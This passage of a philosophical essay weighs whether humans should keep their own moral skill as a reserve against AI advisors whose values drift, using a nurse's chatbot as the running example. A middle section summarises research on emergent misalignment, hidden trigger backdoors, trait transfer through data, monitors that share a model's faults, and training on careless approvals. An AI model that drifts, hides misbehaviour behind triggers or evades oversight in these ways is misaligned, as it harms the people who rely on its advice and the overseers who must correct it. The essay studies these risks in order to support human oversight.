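The philosopher Sasha Mudd draws on Kant to reach a similar conclusion in "Beyond Technocentrism" (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, November 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026), she criticizes the habit of valuing thinking only for what it produces. AI engineers have a good reason to measure a machine by how well it achieves its goals, but it is a mistake to treat this as a complete account of intelligence, and a second mistake to reorganize schools and workplaces as if it were one. Institutions start to rank an activity by its products and then describe it as only a way of making them. Once a machine makes the products more cheaply, the human activity looks like waste. Because the products remain good, nothing that the institution still measures shows a loss.

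Mudd thinks this overlooks what the activity does for the person doing it, which she calls its formative value. People learn to judge by judging, not by receiving someone else's judgments, and they improve by giving reasons in public and answering criticism. Over many years this forms their character, including their habits of attention and their willingness to take responsibility. She concludes that a machine that produces equally good results isn't necessarily an acceptable replacement for the person who used to produce them.

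Mudd's examples are mostly about learning, writing and inquiry, but her argument fits moral judgment at least as well. It contradicts the harmlessness view's premise that people use moral skill only to reach right answers. If Mudd is right, working out her own answers over those ten years would also have made the nurse a different person.

Some of Mudd's argument for this is about consequences, however. In an earlier essay for Prospect, she imagines a fully automated future that arrives without any harm or disruption, and asks whether people should want to live in it. That is the right question to put to the harmlessness view. But part of her answer is that a society without the virtues that come from learning would face "danger of every imaginable kind". *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, a conference paper by Mudd, also describes them as virtues on which societies depend. A perfect advisor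 would remove at least some of that danger. That leaves her claim that a person who thinks for herself is free in a way that a well-advised person is not.

It is also unclear how much self-cultivation Kant's ethics requires. In *Using AI, Using Humanity*, Aylsworth and Castro (2026) defend their earlier argument that students who have ChatGPT write their humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. They were answering Martin Sticker's objection that this would absurdly oblige every student to specialize in the humanities. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, Sticker prefers to start from Kant's ban on treating other people as mere means. Nobody can develop every ability, so a Kantian needs to explain why people may not neglect moral judgment. The natural answer is that everyone has to make moral decisions, whereas a student can avoid philosophy seminars. Gary would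 reply that everyone also has a body, and that this doesn't oblige them to become experts in caring for it.

### What a judge owes the person in the dock

Howell, Eisikovits and Feldman, and Mudd focus mainly on what happens to the person who stops making her own moral judgments. A critic could reply that she should think less about her own development and more about the people her decisions affect. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that those people lose something too.

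Susienka discusses judges, doctors and citizens, who have duties to particular people because of their roles. She thinks a defendant whom a judge sentences to life in prison is entitled to a decision from a person who appreciates what it will mean for his life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. It is a form of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve just because they are human moral agents. An AI can't provide it, in her view, because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share human vulnerability. She would say the same even if human experts agreed with every decision the AI made.

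Susienka thinks a person must make the AI's judgment her own, not just sign it. A judge who merely reports what the AI recommended fails the defendant. Making a judgment one's own takes moral skill. The nurse can read the chatbot's verdict to a family without any, but she can hardly endorse it as right for this patient if she has no idea what makes it right. Susienka also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, because they gradually stop seeing themselves as responsible for their society.

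One objection is that many defendants would rather have the right sentence from a machine than the wrong one from a human judge. Susienka accepts that some would, especially those who have faced bias in the courts, and she wouldn't stop them from choosing an AI judge. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which. This right is compatible with caring most about the people affected, as long as the person it protects can waive it. But it would require some judges, doctors and nurses to keep their moral skill, because the right is worth little if no human can decide well.

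One of Susienka's supporting points doesn't hold if the AI's advice is perfect. She says that when people have to apply the law themselves, they keep asking whether it is just. That questioning is valuable if the AI only predicts what the law requires, but a perfect moral advisor would tell people when a law was unjust.

### Reasoning first, then heeding the AI

The principle of epistemic heed is an attempt to combine Eisikovits and Feldman's concern for human judgment with Bostrom's advice to defer to a superintelligence. Under this principle, people should use their own reason as much as possible while heeding the AI's opinion whenever they can. Heeding means paying careful attention to the opinion without simply giving in to it.

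In practice, the nurse would first reach her own view. She would then read the AI's view, try to understand its reasons and evidence, and compare the two. If they differed, she would take seriously that the AI knows more and lacks many human biases, and try to find out where she had gone wrong. She would make the final decision, but would lean towards the AI's view when the AI was clearly the better judge.

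An advocate of deference will call this a waste of effort, since thinking about the AI's answer doesn't make it more correct. Defenders of the principle compare her to someone who walks to work for the exercise, even though driving is quicker.

The comparison works well as long as she ends up agreeing with the AI. In the case of the missing painkillers, she thinks it over and decides to speak to her colleague first, because he deserves a chance to explain. The AI tells her to go to the ward manager today, because a warning would give the colleague time to alter the records and patients could go without pain relief tonight. If she sees that she had overlooked this, she changes her mind and reports him for reasons that are now her own, so she has exercised her moral skill and the patients are safe.

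But suppose she reads all of this and still thinks she should speak to him first. The AI is perfect by assumption, so she is wrong, and her patients may be harmed if she acts on her own judgment. If she follows the AI, she is deferring to it, with all the shortcomings Howell finds in deference, and she will probably feel like a traitor going to the manager. Under the principle, she should lean towards the AI when its superiority is evident. With a perfect AI it always is, so heeding the AI amounts to deferring to it whenever the disagreement persists.

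The principle still has some use. Unlike Gary, the nurse who thinks first and then defers has practised her judgment, found out that it went wrong, and perhaps learned something for next time. She gives up the final say only when she can't be brought to agree. For someone who values moral skill for its own sake, that seems acceptable, at least when there is time to think. It is less satisfactory for Susienka, because the nurse has to answer for a decision she doesn't believe in.

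### A reason that has nothing to do with safety

All of these reasons for keeping moral skill would apply just as much to an AI advisor that was certain to stay good forever, so they can't show that human moral skill makes an unreliable advisor any safer.

These arguments also favour a different kind of skill from the one safety would require. Another of Howell's characters, Alastair, has strong moral intuitions and a well-developed theory that fits them. He can defend his judgments against anyone, but some of them are false because of a subtle mistake in his reasoning. Howell thinks Alastair has something valuable that people who defer lack. But Alastair could be dangerous as a judge of whether an AI's values had gone wrong, because he would confidently "correct" a good AI wherever it disagreed with his mistake.

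The two aims also differ in who needs the skill. If moral skill is part of a good life, everyone has a reason to keep their own, including people who will never have any influence over an AI. But a few hundred skilled examiners might be enough to catch an AI whose values had changed.

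## The case that human moral skill is a safety reserve

Suppose the nurse's chatbot gives good advice for ten years, and then its maker updates it. The new version gives slightly more weight to sparing the hospital embarrassment. When she asks about a manager who wants an incident report toned down, it suggests wording that leaves out a forty-minute delay in calling a doctor. The advice is as polite and well argued as before, and nobody at the company intended the change.

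If the nurse still has her moral skill, she may think that the patient's family ought to know about the delay, and wonder why the chatbot left it out. If she lost the skill years ago, she will probably copy the chatbot's wording. Defenders of the reserve view want people to keep their moral skill for that eleventh year. They can agree with the harmlessness view that the skill is valuable only for the right answers it brings, as long as the count includes the years when the advisor goes wrong.

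Their argument starts from the point that advice which is reliable today can stop being so, for instance after an update.

The fault may also lie in the values the AI would use to check itself. If the chatbot had an out-of-date table of doses, it could compare the table with a newer one and find the mistake. But if it gives too much weight to the hospital's reputation, it will probably do the same when it reviews its own advice, and it can honestly report that it found nothing wrong. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that flawed training may leave a model with flawed values it isn't aware of, and wants people to keep enough control to correct them. For now it asks Claude to rank human oversight above even its own ethics. The reason it gives is that current models can make mistakes, not that safety ultimately matters more than ethics.

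So somebody else has to notice, which takes moral skill. The toned-down report looks wrong only to someone who sees that the delay matters to the family and that they wouldn't learn of it from this wording. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) criticizes the habit of treating human oversight as a procedure, much like an algorithm, when it is an exercise of moral judgment. A hospital could give its nurses a checklist for spotting bad advice, but the checklist would cover only the faults its writer had foreseen.

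The last step in the argument is that people can't rebuild moral skill quickly. If the skill comes from long practice, as Vallor holds, a hospital that learned on Monday that its AI advisor had gone wrong couldn't restore its nurses' skill by Friday. Hospitals store blood because they can't collect it fast enough once a patient is bleeding, and on the reserve view, people likewise have to maintain moral skill before they need it. The argument applies even to a partial or temporary loss, provided the skill comes back more slowly than the harm builds up.

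Moral skill would also be useful after someone had noticed the chatbot's bad advice. The hospital might have to switch it off for weeks while its maker repaired it, and families would still ask nurses to keep diagnoses secret during that time. Staff who couldn't handle those requests without the chatbot would have a strong reason to leave it running despite the fault.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

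Engineers met a version of this problem long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer had taken over the controls. Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they don't know how to automate, usually watching the system and stepping in when it fails. This can be harder than the old job, and the operators no longer get the practice that would prepare them for it. The more advanced the system is, the more may depend on these out-of-practice operators.

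An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge says an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may be a beginner again. Operators also take over only when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They lose knowledge as well as manual skill, because people most easily recall what they use often. They gain this knowledge only by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

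Bainbridge's remark about generations matters most for moral advice. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. She reports a worry that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have had the chance to learn. A nurse who first consults a chatbot at forty brings twenty years of her own decisions to it, while one who has consulted it since school does not. A hospital therefore can't infer much about its younger nurses from finding that its older ones catch bad advice.

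Supervisors also stop paying attention. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A nurse who ticks a box to confirm that she has reviewed a chatbot's advice may not have taken it in either. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too big to control, which is why Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously. If a chatbot's values shifted a little with every update, the failure would be very hard to notice.

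The comparison isn't exact. The nurse reads each answer because she needs it, so she is less likely to stop paying attention than an operator watching a silent control panel. But the operator can check a temperature against its target, while the nurse has no such target for checking moral advice.

Better machines haven't removed the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's idea to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same case about professional work, and warns that when overseers can no longer do the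 work unaided, their approval is no more than a signature. Both are mainly about expertise in fields such as programming, medicine and law. Extending their argument to moral judgment assumes that moral skill fades in a similar way.

Mitchell and her co-authors describe a further danger. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval, and a tired or out-of-practice user may approve any plan that reads well, including bad ones that an alert user would not approve. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour confident, easily skimmed answers that discourage scrutiny. People who had lost their moral skill might then both contribute to the AI's drift and fail to notice it.

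Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better alignment, meaning better methods for giving AI the aims its designers intend, will make human oversight obsolete. They answer that training on human preferences can't correct a fault in those preferences unless someone checks people's approvals against an independent measure of how carefully they review what they approve.

### How an AI's values can change

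People need a reserve of moral skill only if an AI's good values might change, and recent experiments show how easily training can change them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model some extra training on a particular kind of example. They used 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the reply was code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

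The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected, and did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this broader change emergent misalignment.

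Betley and colleagues also ran comparisons to find the cause. Models they trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. The researchers therefore suspect that the intention behind the examples matters more than their content. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the model seems to generalize from the flawed code to that broader untrustworthiness.

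*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers a further explanation. General misbehaviour fits the training examples better and is more stable than misbehaviour limited to the narrow task, so training tends to reach it first. Training a model to misbehave only on the narrow task is possible, but requires an added penalty. If this is right, a hospital supplier who fine-tuned the nurse's chatbot to write better letters, using examples that gloss over mistakes, might also change what it says about stolen painkillers.

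According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have since produced the effect in several families of models and with several training methods, sometimes even with harmless data, but the rates vary with the model, the data and the set-up. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual test overestimates how common the effect is, because it counts some answers that don't show misbehaviour spreading to new topics.

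*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* showed that training a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model could make the new model misaligned too, even after researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. According to Anthropic, traits transfer this way only between models built on the same base model. An AI checker that shares a base model with the advisor and learns from its output might therefore pick up the faults it is supposed to catch.

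The nurse's hospital could test the AI before using it, but it would have to start again with every new version. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers, however thorough, can guarantee that the model will still behave well after its next update. They also built models that passed the standard tests and then misbehaved after one small, harmless-looking update. They made those models fragile on purpose, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens.

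None of these experiments shows that noticing the change takes moral skill. Some of the models that Betley and colleagues trained praised Nazi ideology, and a nurse wouldn't need fine judgment to see that something was wrong. At the other extreme, they trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. A nurse who never typed that word would see only good advice, however skilled she was. Moral skill helps with changes between these extremes, such as the report that leaves out forty minutes, so the strength of the reserve argument depends partly on how many real changes are of that kind.

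### What the reserve is worth

A simple model can illustrate when human moral skill would make much difference. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a group of hospitals shares one advisor. Its values drift h times a year on average, and each year of undetected drift harms L patients. People detect drift at a rate of d per year, and other checks, such as audits and automated monitors, at a rate of m. A rate of 2 means that detection takes half a year on average. If the two work independently, their rates add up, and the average delay is 1/(d + m) years. The yearly benefit of keeping people skilled is then the harm that the shorter delay prevents:

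h × L × (1/(d_unskilled + m) − 1/(d_skilled + m))

Suppose the advisor drifts once every fifty years (h = 0.02) and harms 1,000 patients for each year that nobody notices (L = 1,000). Suppose also that unskilled people take five years on average to notice (d = 0.2), skilled people take six months (d = 2), and there are no other checks (m = 0). An episode of drift then harms 5,000 patients on average if people are unskilled and 500 if they are skilled. Averaged over the fifty years, skill prevents harm to 90 patients a year.

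If we add checks that would detect drift in three months on average without any help from the nurses (m = 4), skilled people cut the average delay only from 87 days to 61, and the benefit of their skill falls to about 1.4 patients a year. There is some evidence that checks can work. In a test reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified three altered models and raised no false alarm about two normal ones.

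That figure assumes that the other checks work equally well whatever has gone wrong with the AI. Suppose instead that in one in ten AI failures the other checks fail too, perhaps because the automated monitors share the AI's training, or because the auditors learned from the AI what good advice looks like. In those cases only the nurses can notice the problem. The benefit is then one-tenth of 90 plus nine-tenths of 1.4, or about 10.3.

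| Other checks | Average delay with unskilled people | Average delay with skilled people | Patients saved per year by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 6 months | 90 |
| Fast, and never fail together with the AI | 87 days | 61 days | 1.4 |
| Fast, but fail together with the AI one time in ten | 261 days | 73 days | 10.3 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the benefit in the last row comes from the one case in ten where the other checks fail. Making those checks ten times faster would reduce the benefit of human skill only from 10.3 to 9.0, while halving how often they fail along with the AI would reduce it to 5.9. So the value of the reserve depends much more on how independent the other checks are of the AI than on how fast they are.

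The nurses' moral judgment also has to be independent of the advisor. A nurse who has come to share the advisor's blind spots is no faster at noticing them than an unskilled colleague, even if she reasons well.

Other assumptions affect the result. The tenfold gap between skilled and unskilled people is a guess. If skilled people were only twice as fast (d = 0.4), the benefit in the last row would fall from 10.3 to 5.2. The model also assumes that drift is equally common whether or not people are skilled, but the feedback loop that worries Mitchell and colleagues would make it more common when people are unskilled. If unskilled people's careless approval raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.03 episodes a year, the benefit would rise to about 17. Finally, the model treats drift as over once someone notices it, which assumes that people can then stop or retrain the AI.

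### When people would correct a better judge

The model so far includes only cases where people are right to object. If the AI is wiser than they are, many of its best judgments will look like mistakes to them. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, because many doctors believed they felt little pain. If an AI had told nurses at the time that this was gravely wrong, experienced and conscientious staff might well have concluded that its values had drifted.

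Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in industrial plants. If the company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, she asked, whose decision should count when the two disagree? She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes but does not accept the corresponding argument for complete deference. On this argument, when an AI is right more often than its user, any weight the user gives her own opinion risks making her less accurate. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point by comparison with a beginner who can veto Magnus Carlsen's moves.

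To include this in the model, let each false alarm do as much harm as harming C patients, and let f be the number of false alarms a year. The net benefit of skill is then the earlier figure minus C × (f_skilled − f_unskilled). Suppose that skilled people raise one false alarm every two years and unskilled people raise none. Since real drift happens once in fifty years, there are 25 false alarms for every real episode. If each one leads people to change a good advisor, and the change harms 100 patients before anyone reverses it, false alarms harm an average of 50 patients a year. Skill is still worth having if there are no other checks, because it saves 90 patients a year. But where the other checks usually work, skill saves only 10.3 a year, so people would do less harm without it.

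The reply is that people can raise an alarm without making the decision. When a nurse queries a prescription, the dose stays as it is until the doctor or pharmacist has reviewed it. She may know far less pharmacology than they do, and most of her queries may be groundless, but hospitals still want her to ask. If a false alarm about the advisor leads only to a review, and each review is as bad as harm to 5 patients, false alarms do the equivalent of harm to 2.5 patients a year instead of 50. In the last row of the table, skill then still saves about 8. But if the other checks never failed together with the AI, skill would save only 1.4, and even these reviews would do more harm than skill prevents.

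Morally skilled people also might not raise more false alarms than others. People with little moral skill might be alarmed by any unfamiliar advice, or by recent news about AI, in which case skill would reduce the number of false alarms.

Lange proposes a rule of this kind for AI in expert fields. Users should normally defer to an AI with a proven advantage, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations: (1) the question lies outside the area in which others have validated the AI; (2) there is evidence of bias or repeated errors; (3) a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or (4) the user has a reason that the AI has plausibly not considered. When the advice is moral, a person could recognize the first and third situations without much moral skill. The second and fourth are harder, because the nurse has to tell a moral error from a surprising truth, or notice that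 the forty minutes matter and are missing from the advice. Lange also thinks people find it harder to tell when an AI is failing than when a human expert is, since an AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt.

Anthropic asks for similar restraint from Claude. If Claude thinks the people it works for are doing something wrong, it should normally raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own, partly because it may lack context or have reasoned its way to a mistake. Both could also be true of a nurse who thinks the AI has gone wrong.

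Under this reply, somebody still has to judge the alarm. The AI can't do it alone, because its values are in question. Bainbridge points out that if a plant operator who sees a fault calls a more experienced colleague, that colleague will also be out of practice unless he has kept up his own skills. So the reviewers need moral skill, probably more than the person who raised the alarm. They also need time, which is easier to give them if the nurses can do without the advisor for a week. Bainbridge similarly distinguishes plants that operators can shut down cheaply while they look for a fault from processes, such as a flight, that they have to keep going.

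In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines a far more capable AI that acts in humanity's interests. People could insist on making their own decisions and do worse, or they could submit and lose their autonomy, and the more they submitted, the more their ability to decide would fade. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't. A court can remove a guardian who begins to abuse the role, because the judge still has the ability to decide. The comparison suggests that a reserve of human moral skill would let people do the same to an AI, because if all of humanity were under one guardian and had lost the ability to decide, nobody could remove it.

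Reviewers with plenty of moral skill can still get it wrong. A panel of senior surgeons in 1975 might have declared the AI's advice about newborns a fault and told the makers to remove it, and babies would have gone on suffering. The risk would be smaller if the panel had to answer the AI's reasons in writing before overruling it, because some of the surgeons might have found that they had no good answer.

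## Does moral skill fade when people rely on AI?

The harmlessness, intrinsic-worth and reserve views disagree about how much it would matter if people lost their moral skill. There is only limited empirical evidence on whether people who rely on AI advice lose it.

A direct test might follow two groups of nurses for a year, one that takes its moral questions to a chatbot and one that doesn't. Researchers would then remove the chatbot, give both groups unfamiliar cases, and compare how well they noticed what was at stake, explained it and decided what to do. Nobody appears to have published such a test. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) replied to a writer who feared that AI would weaken moral reasoning and other abilities, arguing that showing lasting harm requires evidence of how people manage once the tool is gone.

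Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, collected 937 papers on the harm that digital technology may do to thinking. Of the 584 that reported data, only 21 were about AI. On moral deskilling they found mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews. They were looking only for harms, so they would have wanted to include any convincing demonstration of moral deskilling. *Deskilling dilemma*, an article about clinicians, is typical of this literature. It warns that those who rely too much on AI may fail to recognize when its suggestions conflict with a patient's values, but it reports no measurements. Hardly anyone has tested whether moral skill fades when people rely on AI, so the lack of evidence does not suggest that the skill survives.

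### Moral beliefs after contact with AI

The experiments closest to this question measure what people believe after using AI, not how well they judge. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with a chatbot. In four of the discussions, the researchers had told the chatbot to push for a stricter or more lenient judgment. Participants' judgments shifted in that direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later than on the day of the discussions. The control discussions didn't change their judgments. Participants didn't realize the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

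That result about influence is worrying, but it doesn't show a loss of skill. After a chatbot persuades someone to take a stricter view of lying, that person may weigh honesty against kindness as carefully as before.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets who took moral advice from a robot, found much less lasting influence. Most of the cadets who adopted the robot's advice soon returned to a view based on duty, a "moral rebound" in the study's terms. They evidently still had convictions to return to. But their contact with the robot was short, and returning to an earlier view doesn't show good judgment, because people can rebound from good advice too.

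Other research links AI use to moral relativism, the belief that right and wrong are not absolute. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that employees who used AI for a business-consulting task reported more relativism afterwards. In a survey that questioned employees three times, those who used AI more at work were also more relativist. Relativism predicted more misconduct and more lenient views of other people's misconduct. *The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*, by He, Ni and colleagues, reports a similar link among leaders who manage teams of people and AI.

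A relativist can still judge situations well, but someone who thinks no answer is better than another has less reason to work one out or act on it. The motivational part of moral skill might therefore suffer first. The survey can't show that AI use caused the misconduct, and the experiment measured beliefs after a single task.

### What happens to other skills

There is better evidence about other skills, and it points in more than one direction.

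Calculators, the usual example for the harmlessness view, seem to have done little damage to arithmetic. Hembree and Dessart combined the results of 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at paper-and-pencil mathematics, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hinder them. Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found no harm to the development of pupils' mathematical skills, though the benefits were less consistent when they took tests without calculators.

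These pupils were still having lessons in arithmetic, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when people give up a skill altogether. They do suggest that people can use a tool without losing a skill they are still being taught. The equivalent for moral skill would be children who use chatbots while parents and teachers still expect them to explain what they did and why.

The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. If the AI caused the whole drop, doctors found no adenoma in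 about a fifth of the examinations in which they would previously have found one.

The AI may not have caused the drop. *Brainrot* (2026), which cites the study as evidence of deskilling, says that the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. But the random assignment began only after the AI arrived, and the drop is the difference between the periods before and after its arrival. The patients, the doctors' workload or something else may have changed between those periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) groups the study with earlier evidence that is largely correlational.

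If the effect is real, it suggests that experience may not protect people from losing a skill. These doctors had learned to find polyps long before they had the AI, and they still did some examinations without it. Spotting a polyp is somewhat like noticing a moral problem, since in both cases a person has to see something that nobody has pointed out. But the nurse's chatbot leaves most of the noticing to her, so a closer parallel to the doctors' AI would be one that watched the ward for moral problems.

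Randomized experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI help with mathematics practice on high-school students. Tsipursky reports that nearly 1,000 students took part. Some had a chatbot that would supply answers, some had an AI tutor designed to make them work through the problem, and the rest practised without AI. Practice scores rose by 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so their gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

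Students' good answers during practice were therefore a very poor sign of what they could do alone. For the same reason, the nurse's ten years of good decisions are a poor sign of what the nurse could do alone.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. Their 1,222 participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some had an AI assistant that had each answer in advance, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who lost the AI solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. Those who lost it also skipped more problems, even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

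Part of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. In a second experiment they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Results varied much more with how people said they had used the assistant:

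| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, never offered AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so these figures don't prove that copying answers caused the damage. But the groups had done about equally well beforehand, which makes it less likely that the copiers were simply worse at fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect them, and so give up sooner. That could matter for moral questions, which often look insoluble for the first few minutes. However, participants spent only a quarter of an hour on fractions, with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to someone making moral decisions on a ward for ten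 years.

A study of 5,172 customer support agents found that people can also keep what they learn from an AI. Their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats, and agents then resolved 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the less skilled. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. Tsipursky notes that the study covered one kind of work at one firm, and that outages are weaker evidence than a randomized trial. He tentatively suggests that the results differ from the students' because an agent adapts a suggestion, sees how the customer reacts and uses what she has learned in the next chat, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide.

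If that explanation is right, moral advice may be harder to learn from. The nurse adapts the chatbot's advice and sees what happens, but the outcome is a poor guide to whether the advice was right. She may have been right to report a colleague even if he is furious, or wrong to tone down an incident report even if everyone is pleased. The agent gets a much clearer signal when a customer hangs up satisfied. To learn from moral advice, the nurse would have to rely more on the reasons than on the results, so it matters whether people take the reasons in.

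### Whether people take in the reasons

*ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment on whether people are more likely to follow moral advice when it comes with reasons. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, everyone read advice for or against pushing him, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. Some saw an argument for the advice and others only the recommendation. The table shows how many then thought it right to push.

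| Source of the advice | Advised to push, with reasons | Advised to push, no reasons | Advised not to push, with reasons | Advised not to push, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the reasons given for it. Krügel and colleagues think that people find a dilemma unpleasant and take any advice as an easy way out. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice also rated it as more plausible than others rated the same advice from the moral advisor, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. This fits with people deciding first and finding justifications afterwards.

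Landes and colleagues studied whether advice persuades people because they recognize that its reasons are good or because they defer to whoever gives it. They used everyday problems rather than dilemmas few people ever face, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one of the everyday problems, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online.

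An experiment with 490 people tested whether a bad record makes an AI less persuasive, as it should if people defer to advisors they trust. Half the participants first dealt with an AI that the researchers had told to give useless advice. When one of them asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested trying interpretive dance and buying potted plants. Participants rated this AI far below the good one, but when each AI then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma such as the laptop one, the bad AI changed people's judgments about as much as the good one.

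A further experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons an AI gave for recommending the selfish option. Some participants read good reasons, and others read a bare recommendation that only restated the facts of the case. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Good reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation did. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about as far towards keeping the promise as the bare recommendation moved them away from it.

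Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. This takes some judgment, since participants rejected the sentient laptops. But a nurse who only screens advice for obvious nonsense gets little practice in weighing competing considerations, even if the chatbot explains its advice carefully. In a dissertation that included twenty everyday dilemmas, Wolff similarly found that AI advice persuaded people as much as human advice did, and suggests that people use advice as a mental shortcut.

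These experiments may understate how much reasons matter. The reason to sell the laptop online is an extra $100, and the reason to push the stranger is that four more people will live. Anyone who has read the dilemma already knows this, so a bare recommendation may have prompted participants to supply the reason themselves. Reasons should matter more when they include something the person has missed, such as the chance that a colleague who is warned will alter the records. Participants also had nothing to lose by following the advice, and would never have to explain their choice to someone they know.

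*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that an AI's stated reasons can shape people's moral judgments, but it explains this by saying that reasons make the AI look unbiased and "ethically literate", which would also lead people to defer to it.

A more hopeful result comes from *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), in which 217 university students discussed a dilemma about self-driving cars in groups of three, some of which included an AI. A supportive AI led to more claims with grounds and qualifications, and one that argued back slightly broadened the range of moral considerations. The students' final decisions still depended mainly on the views they had started with. The experiment didn't test whether their reasoning stayed better later without the AI.

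### How often people hand over the whole judgment

Experiments give people advice they didn't ask for. *Who's in Charge?* looked at what people do of their own accord, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI system rated how far the user in each conversation handed moral judgments to Claude. A severe rating meant they did so systematically, for instance by telling Claude that they trusted only its ethical guidance. A moderate rating meant they regularly asked it to rule on right and wrong.

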